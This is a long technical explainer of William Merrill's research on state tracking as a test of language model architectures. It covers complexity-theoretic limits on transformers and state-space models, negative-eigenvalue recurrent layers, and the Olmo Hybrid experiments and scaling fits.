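# William Merrill on state tracking as a test of what language models can do

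## What is state tracking, and why does Merrill treat it as a test?

State tracking is the task of working out the final state of a situation from its starting state and a sequence of updates. Readers do it when they keep track of who holds a letter in a detective story, and programmers do it when they step through code to find a variable's final value. William Merrill, a researcher in the theory of language models, treats it as a test of model architectures because a good architecture should be able to follow a long sequence of changes, whatever its other strengths. Most current language models use the transformer architecture, and Merrill and his co-authors have proved that transformers cannot do the hardest form of state tracking if a conjecture from complexity theory is true.

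The difficulty comes from how a transformer organizes its computation. It processes a text in layers. Within each layer, a mechanism called attention gives every token (a word or piece of a word) information from the tokens before it, and does this for all tokens at the same time. Engineers fix the number of layers when they design the model, so a text of ten thousand tokens passes through as many layers as a text of ten. A recurrent neural network (RNN) instead carries a state, which is a list of numbers, from token to token and updates it at each one, so its chain of dependent steps grows with the text. That makes classical RNNs slow to train, because the hardware must compute each state before the next, whereas a transformer can process all positions of a training text in parallel.

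In *Olmo Hybrid*, their report on a language model that mixes attention layers with recurrent ones, Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) explain intuitively how parallelism limits attention. Attention pools information from many positions at once, but it cannot combine a long series of updates while fully accounting for their order. Successive layers could each apply one update, but then longer texts would need deeper models.

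### Switches and shuffles

Formally, a state tracking problem has a finite set of possible states and a finite set of actions. Given a starting state x and a sequence of actions δ₁, …, δₙ, the task is to output the state that results from applying the actions to x in order. In chess, the states are board positions and the actions are moves.

Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024), in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, drop the starting state and keep only the updates. The updates form a monoid, which is a set with an associative rule for combining two elements into one and an identity element that changes nothing. A group is a monoid in which every element also has an inverse that undoes it. The word problem of a monoid is the task of multiplying out a sequence m₀m₁⋯mₖ of its elements, for sequences of any length. Solving it means finding the net effect of all the updates.

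Word problems vary greatly in difficulty. In a world with just one light switch, 1 could mean "flip it" and 0 "leave it alone". The sequence 0011 then has the same net effect as 0, because the two flips cancel. Only the number of flips matters, so one could read the symbols in any order or divide them among a hundred people to count.

Now take five objects in a row, and let each update swap the contents of two places. Here order matters, as two swaps are enough to show:

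| Updates so far | Place 1 | Place 2 | Place 3 | Place 4 | Place 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | A | B | C | D | E |
| swap(1,3) | C | B | A | D | E |
| swap(1,3), then swap(3,5) | C | B | E | D | A |
| swap(3,5) | A | B | E | D | C |
| swap(3,5), then swap(1,3) | E | B | A | D | C |

The object that began in place 1 ends in place 5 if swap(1,3) comes before swap(3,5), and in place 3 if the order is reversed. Counting how many times each swap occurs is therefore not enough to determine where the object ends up. Five objects can be rearranged in 120 ways. These rearrangements form a group called S5, and composing a long sequence of them is called the S5 word problem.

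### Why five objects are enough

Complexity theorists measure parallelism with circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates. A circuit's depth is its longest chain of gates from input to output, and it represents the time a perfectly parallel computer would need. TC0 is the class of problems that circuits with threshold gates can solve in constant depth and polynomial size. A threshold gate outputs 1 if at least k of its inputs are 1. Constant depth means the longest chain stays the same length however long the input grows, and polynomial size means the number of gates grows no faster than a fixed power of the input length.

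The light switch problem is in TC0. One layer of threshold gates can test in parallel whether the input contains at least one flip, at least two, at least three and so on, and a couple more layers can use the results to compute whether the total is odd.

NC1 is the class of problems that circuits of two-input gates can solve in depth that grows logarithmically with input length. The S5 word problem is in NC1 because regrouping the rearrangements without changing their order leaves the result unchanged. A circuit can therefore combine neighbouring rearrangements in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on until one is left. A thousand rearrangements take ten rounds and a million take twenty, and each round needs only lookups in a fixed multiplication table. NC1 contains TC0, and complexity theorists widely conjecture that NC1 is strictly larger.

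A problem is NC1-complete if it lies in NC1 and every other problem in NC1 can be turned into it by a very simple rewriting of the input. A constant-depth solution to one such problem would therefore give constant-depth solutions to every problem in NC1. Merrill's argument rests on David Barrington's 1989 theorem that the word problem of every finite non-solvable group is NC1-complete. S5 is the standard example. Its subgroup A5, the 60 rearrangements that an even number of swaps can produce, is the smallest non-solvable group, and its word problem is just as hard.

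"Solvable" is a technical term for a group that can be reduced, by repeating one procedure, to the single rearrangement that changes nothing. The procedure performs one update, then a second, then undoes the first, then undoes the second. If the order of the two updates doesn't matter, everything returns to where it started. Otherwise, some rearrangement is left over. The leftovers from all pairs of updates, together with everything their combinations produce, form the collection used in the next round. For four objects, the collection shrinks from 24 rearrangements to 12, then 4, then 1, so the group is solvable. For five, it shrinks from 120 to 60 and then stops shrinking, because those 60 rearrangements form the group A5, whose leftovers generate all of A5 again.

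Barrington's proof uses this property to encode logic as rearrangements of five objects. "False" is the rearrangement that leaves everything in place, and "true" is a fixed cycle through all five objects. To encode "P and Q", the proof runs the sequence for P, the sequence for Q, the inverse of P's sequence and then the inverse of Q's. If either statement is false, its sequence and inverse change nothing, so the other statement's sequence and inverse cancel. If both are true, the result, for a suitable choice of cycles, is again a cycle through all five objects. Negation takes one extra rearrangement, and nesting these constructions turns any circuit of logarithmic depth into a sequence of polynomial length. In a solvable group, after a few levels of nesting the combined sequence would leave everything in place even when both statements were true. Any computation in NC1 can therefore be expressed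 as a sequence of rearrangements of five objects.

Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal showed in 2023 that fixed-depth transformers can solve only problems in TC0, and the 2024 paper extended this result to early state-space models, a recurrent family. If TC0 and NC1 differ, the S5 word problem is outside TC0, so neither kind of model can solve it.

Transformers also cannot solve many harder problems, under similar conjectures. Merrill and colleagues focus on state tracking because of what they call the expressivity thesis, which holds that an architecture should be able to represent as many naturalistic problems as possible while staying trainable and scalable. These goals conflict, because an architecture that could solve every polynomial-time problem could not, on standard assumptions, train in parallel over long texts. The S5 word problem needs only logarithmic depth, which is still very parallel,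 so an architecture can gain the ability to solve it with almost no loss of training speed. On this view, a transformer's failure at state tracking is a defect that a better design could repair.

### The same problem in code, stories and chess

People don't use language models to multiply permutations, so the case for the test depends on showing that this problem is part of tasks they do care about.

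Code is the easiest example. Suppose a Python program opens with `a, b, c, d, e = range(5)`, which gives the five variables the values 0 to 4. Many lines such as `a, c = c, a` then swap two values each, and the last line begins `assert a ==`. To predict the next token reliably, a model has to compose all the swaps. A story can pose the same problem. In an example from Merrill and colleagues' 2024 paper, Alice, Bob, Carl, Dan and Emma each have a coin, and every coin is a dime except Carl's. Alice and Carl trade coins. Working out who has the coin that isn't a dime after enough further trades is the S5 word problem in everyday terms.

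Chess takes more work, and the 2024 paper gives a full reduction, a recipe for rewriting any S5 problem as a chess problem. The five objects are a black rook on a8 and black queens on b8, c8, d8 and e8. To swap the pieces on a8 and c8, Black plays a8 to a7, c8 to c6, a7 to c7, c6 to a6, c7 to c8 and a6 to a8. Between these moves, White moves a piece from a1 to b1 and back. After these twelve moves, the two pieces have changed places and the rest of the board is unchanged. Since queens can make every move that a rook can, the same twelve moves work whichever of the five pieces are on the two squares.

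Similar manoeuvres perform the other swaps, and any rearrangement can be built from swaps, so each element of S5 becomes a fixed string of moves. If the rook is on a8 at the end, the first object has returned to the first place. The translation replaces each symbol separately and adds no computing power of its own, so anything able to follow all such games can solve an NC1-complete problem. Merrill and his co-authors ignore the rule that repeated positions lead to a draw, and they note that a standard game can reach this starting position.

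### How far the argument reaches

The chess result assumes that each move is recorded only by its source and target squares. Standard notation also gives the type of piece, which Merrill and his coauthors acknowledge may make tracking easier. The result for stories also depends on format. If a narrator says which object goes into which box, the last mention of an object gives its location, and there is no need to combine the earlier moves. Merrill and his coauthors say that the format Najoung Kim and Sebastian Schuster used to test entity tracking in 2023 is not NC1-complete for this reason. Only some versions of entity tracking and code evaluation are therefore hard in this sense.

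The reductions also run in only one direction. If a model cannot solve S5, it must fail to track some sequences of chess moves, but this doesn't show how often such sequences occur in real games. The abstract of the 2024 paper describes state-space models as "provably unable to accurately track chess moves with certain notation", while its introduction correctly adds "at least in the worst case". The theorem is also about sequences that grow without limit while the number of layers stays fixed. A network deep enough to carry out twenty rounds of pairwise combination could in principle follow a million updates, though training might not find that solution.

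*Ceiling of a Task* (2026), a paper on when transformers can succeed without a chain of thought (intermediate steps that a model writes out before its answer), shows that the A5 word problem is hard on average, not just in the worst case, if a slightly strengthened form of the usual conjecture holds. Results of this kind are possible for groups because one can disguise any sequence of group elements as a random one. To do this, one picks random elements r₁, …, rₙ, replaces g₁ with g₁r₁, and replaces each later gᵢ with the product of the inverse of rᵢ₋₁, gᵢ and rᵢ. The random elements cancel between neighbours, so the new product is g₁g₂⋯gₙrₙ, and multiplying it by the inverse of rₙ recovers the original answer. A circuit that did well on most random sequences could therefore handle any sequence by solving several disguised copies and taking a majority vote. The average-case result applies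 to random sequences, though, and real programs and chess games are not random.

Transformers had done well on real chess games before Merrill's proof appeared. Toshniwal and colleagues (2021), in *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking*, trained transformer language models on games from a large database, using a notation that gives only the source and target squares of each move. Given a game up to the source square of a move, a model can reliably supply a legal target square only if it has tracked which piece stands on that square and what blocks its path. Toshniwal reported in a 2022 thesis, *Efficient and Interpretable Neural Models for Entity Tracking*, that the transformers learned to track the board when they had enough training data. With less data, access to the board state during training consistently improved their performance.

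This does not contradict the theorem, because ordinary games end after some dozens of moves and do not consist of queens endlessly changing places. It does show that a model can track state well in practice without having a general solution. The newer *Chess-World-Model* (2026), a benchmark of ten million games, is closer to the formal problem because it trains models to output the complete game state after every move. Merrill has come to doubt that the hardest case is representative. In *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models*, Petty, Merrill and Sabharwal (2026) suggest that easier kinds of state tracking may matter more in practice, and their benchmark, StateBench, has four levels of difficulty. *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (2026) points out that only the top level bears on the TC0 argument, since the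 other three contain no non-solvable group.

The conjecture that TC0 ≠ NC1 appears to be unproven as of early December 2026. In 2024 Merrill and colleagues acknowledged that no one had shown unconditionally that any polynomial-time problem lies outside TC0. That was worth rechecking in late 2026, when AI systems were settling old questions in complexity theory within days of one another. In November Anthropic and OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. Lance Fortnow explained in *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, why the result does not carry over to ordinary complexity classes. It concerns circuits that add and multiply, which could be much weaker than circuits of logic gates, and Fortnow sees no technique in it for separating the traditional classes. The StateBench paper, also from November, still lists TC0 ≠ NC1 as an assumption.

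Nobody knows how long the question will stay open. Fortnow thinks that P versus NP "remains far out of reach for man or machine". Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, a blog post from the following day, expects a proof of P ≠ NP before long. He also warns against relying on consensus. Many specialists had been extremely confident that the exponent of matrix multiplication, which governs how fast the work grows with the size of the matrices, would turn out to be 2, but OpenAI has now proved that it is 9/4. Experts also widely believe that TC0 and NC1 differ, but they have not proved it. If the two were equal, the argument that transformers cannot solve S5 would fail. That would not show that transformers can solve it, because TC0 is only an upper limit on what they can do and a given transformer may fall well short of it.

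Merrill's position has also broadened since 2024, when his complaint was only about state tracking. Merrill and colleagues now also treat recall, the ability to fetch an exact item from earlier in the text, as a capability that separates architectures. In their example, again in Python, a program defines a long list called `bits`, sets `a = 36`, and ends with `assert bits[a] ==`. Attention can go straight to the right entry. A recurrent network must store the entire list in a fixed-size state, which is impossible if the list is long enough. The recurrent network therefore fails a test that the transformer passes, and unlike the claim about S5, this failure does not depend on any conjecture.

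## Which architectures can track state?

*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) proves that transformers stay within TC0 by showing that constant-depth threshold circuits can carry out everything a transformer layer does. Most of a layer's operations involve one position, or one pair of positions, at a time. Only attention combines information from the whole text, by adding up weighted vectors. Threshold circuits can add any number of terms in constant depth, so each layer needs a fixed depth, and so does any fixed number of layers. The proof assumes that numbers have about log n bits for a text of n tokens, because with a fixed number of bits a transformer couldn't spread its attention evenly over a long text.

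In their 2024 paper, Merrill and colleagues extended the TC0 limit to two state-space models (SSMs), S4 and Mamba, although recurrent models seem like they should escape this argument. Albert Gu and colleagues had claimed in 2021 that SSMs can simulate general RNNs.

### Why S4 and Mamba share the transformer's limit

An SSM layer computes its state at token i as hᵢ = Aᵢhᵢ₋₁ + Bᵢxᵢ, where xᵢ is the input and Aᵢ and Bᵢ are matrices. Starting from an empty state, three tokens give

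h₃ = A₃A₂B₁x₁ + A₃B₂x₂ + B₃x₃.

This is a sum, which constant-depth circuits can compute. The only part that could be hard is multiplying the long strings of A matrices in front of the early inputs.

S4 uses the same matrix A at every token, so the product of the matrices over a sequence is a power of A. Constant-depth threshold circuits can compute powers of a fixed-size matrix. Mamba lets the matrix vary with the token but keeps it diagonal, so each component of the state is multiplied by its own number and never mixes with the others. A product of diagonal matrices therefore reduces to separate products of ordinary numbers, which constant-depth threshold circuits can also compute.

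The answer to an S5 word problem depends on the order of the permutations, but diagonal matrices give the same product in any order, and so do powers of a single matrix. A Mamba layer can fade a stored value, but it can't move the value into another component's place, as a swap requires. The nonlinear steps that Mamba applies between layers don't help enough, because they act on a layer's output and not inside the recurrence.

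Gu and colleagues reached a conflicting result because their simulation of an RNN needs an unlimited number of layers, while the 2024 proof fixes the number. The proof also assumes that the recurrent formula and the unrolled sum give the same answer, which is exactly true for real numbers but only approximately true in computer arithmetic.

### An experiment with three groups

To see whether trained models behave this way, Merrill and colleagues used three groups with 60 elements each, so that the size of the multiplication table would not affect the comparison. Z60 is addition modulo 60, where order doesn't matter. In A4×Z5 order matters, but the group is solvable and its word problem lies in TC0. The word problem for A5 is NC1-complete. The models read a sequence of elements and had to output the running product at every step. For each sequence length, the researchers recorded the fewest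 layers that achieved more than 90% accuracy.

An RNN needed only one layer for all three groups, whatever the sequence length, as did a modified S4 (described below). Transformers, S4 and Mamba needed more layers as the sequences grew, but only for the two groups where order matters. Transformers needed at least as many layers as S4 and Mamba, and often more.

The A5 result fits the theorem, but the theorem does not account for the A4×Z5 result, since constant-depth circuits can solve that problem. Merrill and colleagues left open whether these architectures are unable to express the solution or training fails to find it. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* later proved that if an architecture can track each of several simple structures with its own block of layers, stacking the blocks lets it track the structure they compose. A4×Z5 breaks down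 into cyclic groups of two, three and five elements, so any architecture that can count modulo 2, 3 and 5 can express the solution, and its difficulty must come from training.

The models were trained and tested on sequences of the same length, so the experiment doesn't show whether a one-layer solution keeps working on longer ones.

### Matrices that can swap

The 2024 paper proposes two fixes. One is to apply a nonlinear function to the state at every update, but this turns the SSM back into an RNN and makes parallel training harder. The other is to let each token choose its own matrix, which need not be diagonal. A state that tracks one of five shuffled objects can then be a list of five numbers, with a 1 at the object's current place and 0 elsewhere, and each rearrangement is a 5×5 matrix that moves the 1 to its new place. Multiplying these matrices is the S5 word problem, so one layer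 solves it. Training stays parallel because hardware can multiply the matrices in pairs, using the same regrouping that puts the S5 word problem in NC1.

Full matrices are expensive, however, because a state with d components needs d² numbers for every token. DeltaNet and its successor Gated DeltaNet (GDN) use a cheaper form that a single vector k of length 1 determines. Leaving out a decay factor, GDN multiplies its state by I − βkkᵀ, where I is the identity matrix and β lies between 0 and 1. Grazzi, Siems and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues*, proposed doubling the range of β. The smallest example in the Olmo Hybrid report shows why this matters. Take k = (1, −1)/√2, so that

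kkᵀ = ½ [[1, −1], [−1, 1]].

With β = 1, the original version gives I − kkᵀ = ½ [[1, 1], [1, 1]]. This matrix averages a pair of stored values, so 3 and 7 become 5 and 5, and no later step can recover which was which. With the doubled range, the layer can instead apply I − 2kkᵀ = [[0, 1], [1, 0]], which swaps the values to give 7 and 3.

An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix scales vectors along a given direction. Both matrices leave vectors along (1, 1) unchanged. Along k, the averaging matrix has eigenvalue 0 and the swapping matrix has eigenvalue −1, hence the name "negative eigenvalues". To swap two of five values, k must have 1/√2 in one of their positions, −1/√2 in the other and zeros elsewhere. Every permutation in S5 can be built from swaps, so a fixed-depth GDN model with this change can solve the hard case.

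Grazzi and colleagues found that models of this kind need negative eigenvalues even to track whether a light switch is on or off over long sequences at fixed numerical precision. Allowing negative eigenvalues takes almost no extra computation, but Merrill and colleagues note that the hybrids Qwen3-Next, Kimi Linear and Qwen 3.5 don't allow them.

### Combining tracking with recall

The Olmo Hybrid report also combines state tracking with recall, in a task Merrill and colleagues call state-based recall. A program defines a long list of bits, sets five variables to positions in that list and swaps the variables many times. The model must then give the value of `bits[a]`.

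Neither attention nor GDN can solve this task alone. The swaps contain the S5 word problem, which a fixed-depth transformer can't solve if TC0 and NC1 differ, and a long enough list won't fit in an RNN's state. A hybrid can solve the task by using GDN layers to compose the swaps and find where `a` now points, then an attention layer to fetch the bit at that position. Attention can also go first and fetch all five bits, which GDN then swaps. Switching layer type once is enough for this task, and whether switching more often adds power is an open question. Given enough blank padding tokens to compute on, hybrids can solve every problem in NC1, because attention can rewrite any such problem as a sequence of swaps and GDN can compose them.

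The report tests this with small four-layer models trained on short Python-like programs. The table gives accuracy at the hardest setting. Random guessing would score 20% on state tracking, which has five possible answers, and 50% on the other tasks, where the answer is a single bit.

| Model | State tracking, 128 updates | Recall, 128 bits | State-based recall, 128 swaps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
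| Chance | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Transformer | 0.23 | 0.96 | 0.54 |
| GDN with negative eigenvalues | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| GDN without them | 0.22 | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| Hybrid with negative eigenvalues | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Hybrid without them | 0.36 | 1.00 | 0.57 |

The hybrid without negative eigenvalues scored 0.57, or 146 correct answers out of 256, where guessing would give about 128. Each model's reported score is its best from a sweep of settings, so this result is barely distinguishable from guessing. Adding attention to a recurrent model is therefore not enough by itself to track state.

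The transformer's scores agree with the theory, but they are hard to interpret. Its state tracking accuracy was only 0.51 with four updates and 0.28 with eight, the shortest length it trained on. A theorem about sequences that grow without limit can't explain a failure at eight updates, so the transformer must also have had trouble learning. By contrast, the hybrid without negative eigenvalues scored 0.96 with 64 updates, the longest programs it trained on, and fell to 0.36 when the length doubled.

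### Linear or nonlinear updates?

Supporters of recurrence disagree about whether the state update should be linear. Linear updates are attractive because hardware can combine them in pairs before computing the state they will act on. Applying A₁h + b₁ and then A₂h + b₂ gives (A₂A₁)h + (A₂b₁ + b₂), which is a single update of the same form. A nonlinear function between the two updates prevents them from being combined this way.

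*Why Are Linear RNNs More Parallelizable?* (Merrill, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares the circuit depth that transformers, linear RNNs and nonlinear RNNs need. A transformer needs depth proportional to the logarithm of the context length, which is 16 to 20 for contexts of 64,000 to a million tokens. A linear RNN multiplies this by a factor that is about 3 at these lengths and grows extremely slowly. A nonlinear RNN, even one whose numbers have only log n bits for a context of n tokens, probably needs depth proportional to the square of the logarithm, which multiplies the transformer's figure by 16 to 20. This last result is uncertain because the lower bound depends on an open problem in complexity theory. All these depths are for idealised circuits, and real training times depend on many other factors.

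Nonlinear RNNs are slower to train but more powerful. In one of the paper's tests, a model reads the links of a graph in order and decides whether a path leads from one node to another. Every architecture learned this for graphs of up to 100 nodes, but only the nonlinear RNN remained nearly perfect on graphs of up to 300. On a second task, multiplying long sequences of 3×3 matrices, the linear RNNs DeltaNet and RWKV-7 did about as well as the nonlinear RNN, while transformers and Mamba did much worse. Merrill and colleagues leave open whether the additional power of nonlinear RNNs justifies the slower training.

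In *M²RNN*, Mishra, Tan and colleagues (2026) argue that nonlinear RNNs can work as language models, and that their weak record so far is due to small states. They give their own nonlinear layer a matrix-sized state like GDN's. At each step the layer passes its update through tanh, a function that squashes any number into the range from −1 to 1, which keeps the state from growing without bound. The layer has to process training texts one token at a time. To limit the slowdown, Mishra and colleagues suggest replacing just one recurrent layer of a hybrid with theirs, which keeps training throughput within 6% of the all-GDN version.

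To test state tracking on sequences longer than those seen in training, they trained models to compose rearrangements of three objects (the group S3) on sequences of length 128 and tested them on lengths up to 512. M²RNN and an older nonlinear RNN stayed at 99.5% accuracy or above. GDN with negative eigenvalues never learned the task. Gated DeltaProduct, a linear variant that applies two GDN-style matrices per token, was nearly perfect up to length 256 and then deteriorated, even though it can express a solution in theory.

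*Rethinking State Tracking in Recurrent Models Through Error Control Dynamics* (Chung, Choi and Kim, 2026) gives a possible reason. Some sequences of updates, such as the same swap performed twice, should leave every state unchanged. Over such a sequence, a linear tracker multiplies its internal representation c of a state by a matrix A and adds a vector b. A perfect tracker must get c back, so Ac + b = c for every state. Subtracting this equation for two states c and c′ gives A(c − c′) = c − c′. The matrix therefore preserves the differences between states, and an error along the same directions stays at full size. The tracker can't shrink these errors without also shrinking the differences it needs to preserve. A nonlinear update can pull a slightly wrong representation back to the nearest correct one, much as rounding turns 0.97 into 1.

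Trained models are never perfect, so small errors add up until neighbouring states become indistinguishable. Chung and colleagues trained models on sequences of length up to 60, then measured the longest length, up to 1,000, at which accuracy stayed at 90% or more. A plain tanh RNN reached 1,000 on the light switch problem, on counting modulo six and on S3. GDN also reached 1,000 on the light switch, but with two layers it reached only 100 on counting and 200 on S3, and with one layer it learned neither. Among the linear models trained on S3, the point where errors grew to half the gap between states predicted the length at which accuracy failed well (a correlation of 0.87 on logarithmic scales).

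The input format probably explains part of the difference between this result and GDN's perfect score on 128 updates in the Olmo Hybrid tests. Chung and colleagues draw each update from the whole group, and S3 includes rotations that move all three objects at once. A single GDN step can swap two values but can't rotate three, which takes two swaps. In the Olmo Hybrid programs, each update is a line of code several tokens long, so the layer has several steps to carry it out. Those tests also went to only twice the training length, compared with almost seventeen times in Chung and colleagues' experiments, so they leave the objection about accumulating errors largely unanswered.

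The objection has limits too. One linear model, an RNN whose gates depend only on the input, reached 1,000 on S3 with two layers. Chung and colleagues tested only solvable groups, so none of them is the hard case from Merrill's argument. They also say their results don't make linear models unsuitable for language modelling, and they suggest hybrids with attention or nonlinear layers as a possible remedy.

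### What depth buys a transformer

A transformer can also gain power without recurrence if its depth grows with the length of the text. In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) prove that depth proportional to the logarithm of the text's length is enough to track state over any finite set of states, including the S5 word problem, and to decide whether two nodes of a graph are connected. Doubling the text's length therefore requires only a fixed number of extra layers. In their experiments, the depth transformers needed to learn such tasks closely matched the depth predicted by the theory.

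Transformers do find solutions of this kind. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) trained and fine-tuned language models to compose rearrangements, then examined how they did it. The models consistently learned one of two mechanisms. One closely resembles an associative scan, with the same pairwise combination of updates spread over successive layers. The other first works out whether the total number of swaps is even or odd, as in the light switch problem. For five objects, this rules out half of the 120 possible arrangements, and a scan then finds the correct one among the rest.

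## Do architectures that track state make better language models?

Composing swaps is a narrow skill, and an architecture that can do it may not predict ordinary text any better. Merrill expects that it will because of the expressivity thesis, which he set out in his 2025 doctoral dissertation and which he and his colleagues quote in the Olmo Hybrid report. He argues that text contains many subtasks that nobody can list in advance, so designers should choose an architecture that rules out as few of them as possible while remaining trainable and scalable, and rely on training to find the right solution.

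Being able to track state might not make a language model better. In classical machine learning, a model that can represent more functions has more ways to overfit its training data, so restrictions that suit the task usually help. Merrill and colleagues reply that deep networks seem to favour simple solutions anyway, which protects even very flexible models from overfitting. They accept, however, that it isn't obvious why state tracking should help on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge and reasoning that doesn't involve tracking five objects as they are shuffled.

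### Two models from one recipe

Olmo 3 7B is a transformer with 7 billion parameters from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). For Olmo Hybrid, Merrill and colleagues kept most of its recipe but replaced three of every four attention layers with GDN layers, using the negative eigenvalues that let GDN swap values. They also narrowed the layers slightly so that the two models nearly matched in size (7.0 and 6.8 billion parameters) and training speed.

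Both models trained on about six trillion tokens. Olmo Hybrid needed 49% fewer tokens than Olmo 3 to reach the same MMLU accuracy. It needed 35% fewer tokens to reach the same loss (a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token) on text from Common Crawl, a large collection of web pages.

Olmo Hybrid also did better on long texts. On the benchmark RULER, at a length of 64,000 tokens, it scored 76.9 and Olmo 3 scored 70.9 when both used YaRN, a method for adapting a trained model to longer texts. Olmo Hybrid scored 85.0 with DroPE, a newer method that removes attention's explicit position signals, but Merrill and colleagues give no DroPE score for Olmo 3, so only the YaRN scores allow a fair comparison of the architectures. At 4,000 tokens, Olmo 3 scored higher, 95.8 to 92.8. Part of the long-text result may be due to which layers GDN replaced. In Olmo 3, those layers attend only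 to a sliding window of 4,096 tokens, whereas a GDN state can carry information from anywhere earlier in the text.

The next table gives scores after the main pretraining run and after mid-training, a shorter stage on selected data.

| Benchmarks | Olmo 3, pretraining | Olmo Hybrid, pretraining | Olmo 3, mid-training | Olmo Hybrid, mid-training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Code | 19.6 | 17.1 | 32.1 | 32.9 |
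| Mathematics | 23.3 | 27.0 | 59.8 | 61.2 |
| Multiple choice, science | 64.0 | 67.4 | 67.3 | 70.9 |
| Multiple choice, other | 71.9 | 75.5 | 78.2 | 81.3 |
| General question answering | 68.5 | 66.8 | 71.3 | 73.6 |

Code is Merrill's main example of text that requires state tracking, yet the hybrid was worse at coding after pretraining and less than a point better after mid-training. Its gains on multiple-choice questions were larger and more consistent. But coding benchmarks are a weak test of the theory, because they mostly ask a model to write a short program rather than trace one through a hundred assignments.

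The comparison isn't perfectly controlled either. Olmo Hybrid used an improved data mix, made for the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3, and a different learning-rate schedule. Merrill and colleagues saw similar trends early in training when they tried the older mix.

Post-training, which turns a base model into an assistant, gave mixed results. After the last of three stages, the hybrid scored 73.6 on MMLU, against 69.1 for Olmo 3, but 10.2 on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, against 20.4 for Olmo 3. The team had reused Olmo 3's post-training recipe with few changes. Nathan Lambert, who led the post-training, guesses in Interconnects' *Olmo Hybrid and future LLM architectures* that the hybrid learns differently enough to need examples from different teacher models.

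The hybrid's scores also dropped sharply unless the team turned off some standard software optimizations, and turning them off slowed the model down. Merrill and colleagues suspect that small rounding differences compound with each recurrent update. Storing the recurrent state at higher precision brought the scores back to a similar level. Chung and colleagues found a comparable build-up of errors in small linear models.

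### What the scaling laws show

To compare architectures under matched conditions, Merrill and colleagues trained transformers, pure GDN models and hybrids at seven sizes, from 60 million to 1 billion parameters, on identical data. For each architecture they fitted the losses with the formula

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. A lower B means that the model needs less data to reach a given loss, if everything else is equal.

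Ai2's *Introducing Olmo Hybrid* (2026) acknowledges that when all five constants are free, the uncertainty is too large to tell the architectures apart. Merrill and colleagues therefore set both exponents to 0.22 for every architecture and refitted the rest. B was then 83.7 for the hybrid (95% confidence interval 80.2 to 87.1) and 94.9 for the transformer (88.7 to 102.0). Because loss falls slowly with data, this 12% difference means the hybrid needs about 43% fewer tokens to bring the term B/D^0.22 down to the same value.

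However, the same fit also puts E about 0.03 higher for the hybrid, a difference within the margin of error. At 7 billion parameters and 6 trillion tokens, that is enough to cancel the hybrid's advantage in A and B, so the formula predicts a loss of about 2.2 for both architectures. The finished models did differ, with losses of 2.14 for Olmo Hybrid and 2.17 for Olmo 3, but the one statistically solid coefficient does not predict that gap by itself.

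Merrill and colleagues base their projections on the fit with free exponents, which favours the hybrid more. To reach the same loss, a transformer would need 1.3 times as many tokens as a hybrid at 1 billion parameters and 1.9 times as many at 70 billion. The confidence intervals, 0.67 to 4.02 and 0.71 to 5.81, both include values below 1, which would mean that the hybrid needs more data.

### From expressivity to data efficiency

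Merrill and colleagues also offer a theory of why a more expressive model should need less data. They start from the quantization model, which Michaud and colleagues proposed in 2023 to explain why loss falls so smoothly. It treats language modelling as a very large number of separate tasks, each of which a model has either learned or not. Every token depends on exactly one task, and the k-th most common task has a frequency proportional to 1/k^(α+1). (This α describes the data and is not the exponent in the formula above.)

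A model learns a task once it has seen T tokens that depend on it, and its loss on those tokens then drops by a fixed amount. A task that occurs once in a million tokens therefore takes about T million tokens to learn. Models learn common tasks before rare ones, and the many small drops in loss add up to a smooth power law.

To this Merrill and colleagues add expressivity. They assume that an architecture is unable to express a given task with probability ε, however common the task is. It can still approximate such a task with something like a large lookup table of common cases, but this takes T′ relevant tokens, where T′ is at least T. If a learned task lowers the loss equally in both cases, B is proportional to

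(1 − ε)T^β + εT′^β, where β = α/(α + 1).

When T′ is larger than T, a more expressive architecture has a smaller ε and so a smaller B, while β stays the same. This agrees with the scaling experiments, which found a difference in B but no clear difference in the exponents or in E.

Under the theory, inexpressible tasks might also take more parameters to learn, or remain partly unlearned however much data the model sees. Ai2 uses the second idea in its announcement when it explains that inexpressible subtasks add to the irreducible loss, E. The fits don't clearly support this, because E is not reliably lower for the hybrid. Merrill and colleagues conclude that the version in which only T′ differs fits best.

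That conclusion makes a gain on MMLU harder to explain. In the theory, expressivity can help with unrelated tasks because a model frees parameters on the tasks it can newly express and uses them on others. The best-fitting version has no freed parameters, so a gain on MMLU would have to come from questions that themselves depend on newly expressible tasks.

Merrill and colleagues prove that loss falls as ε falls, given these assumptions. They assume, but do not prove, that language divides into separate tasks, that inexpressible tasks take more data, and that ordinary text contains many tasks that a hybrid can express and a transformer can't. Much depends on the last assumption. Suppose that a hybrid could express everything and that a transformer needed 100 times as many examples to learn the tasks it can't express. To produce the measured ratio of 94.9 to 83.7, about 8% of all tokens would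 have to depend on such tasks. If the transformer needed a million times as many examples, 0.7% would be enough. Merrill and colleagues warn against taking the model's numbers literally, and they do not estimate this share.

### How many examples does state tracking take?

The assumption that transformers need more data for state tracking has experimental support. In *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models*, Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues (2026) searched for the smallest training set from which a model could learn to add numbers modulo m, testing it on new sequences of the same lengths. In more than 200,000 training runs, they compared a six-layer transformer with two single-layer recurrent models, an LSTM (a classical nonlinear RNN) and a linear RNN with full matrices, like those Merrill proposed in 2024.

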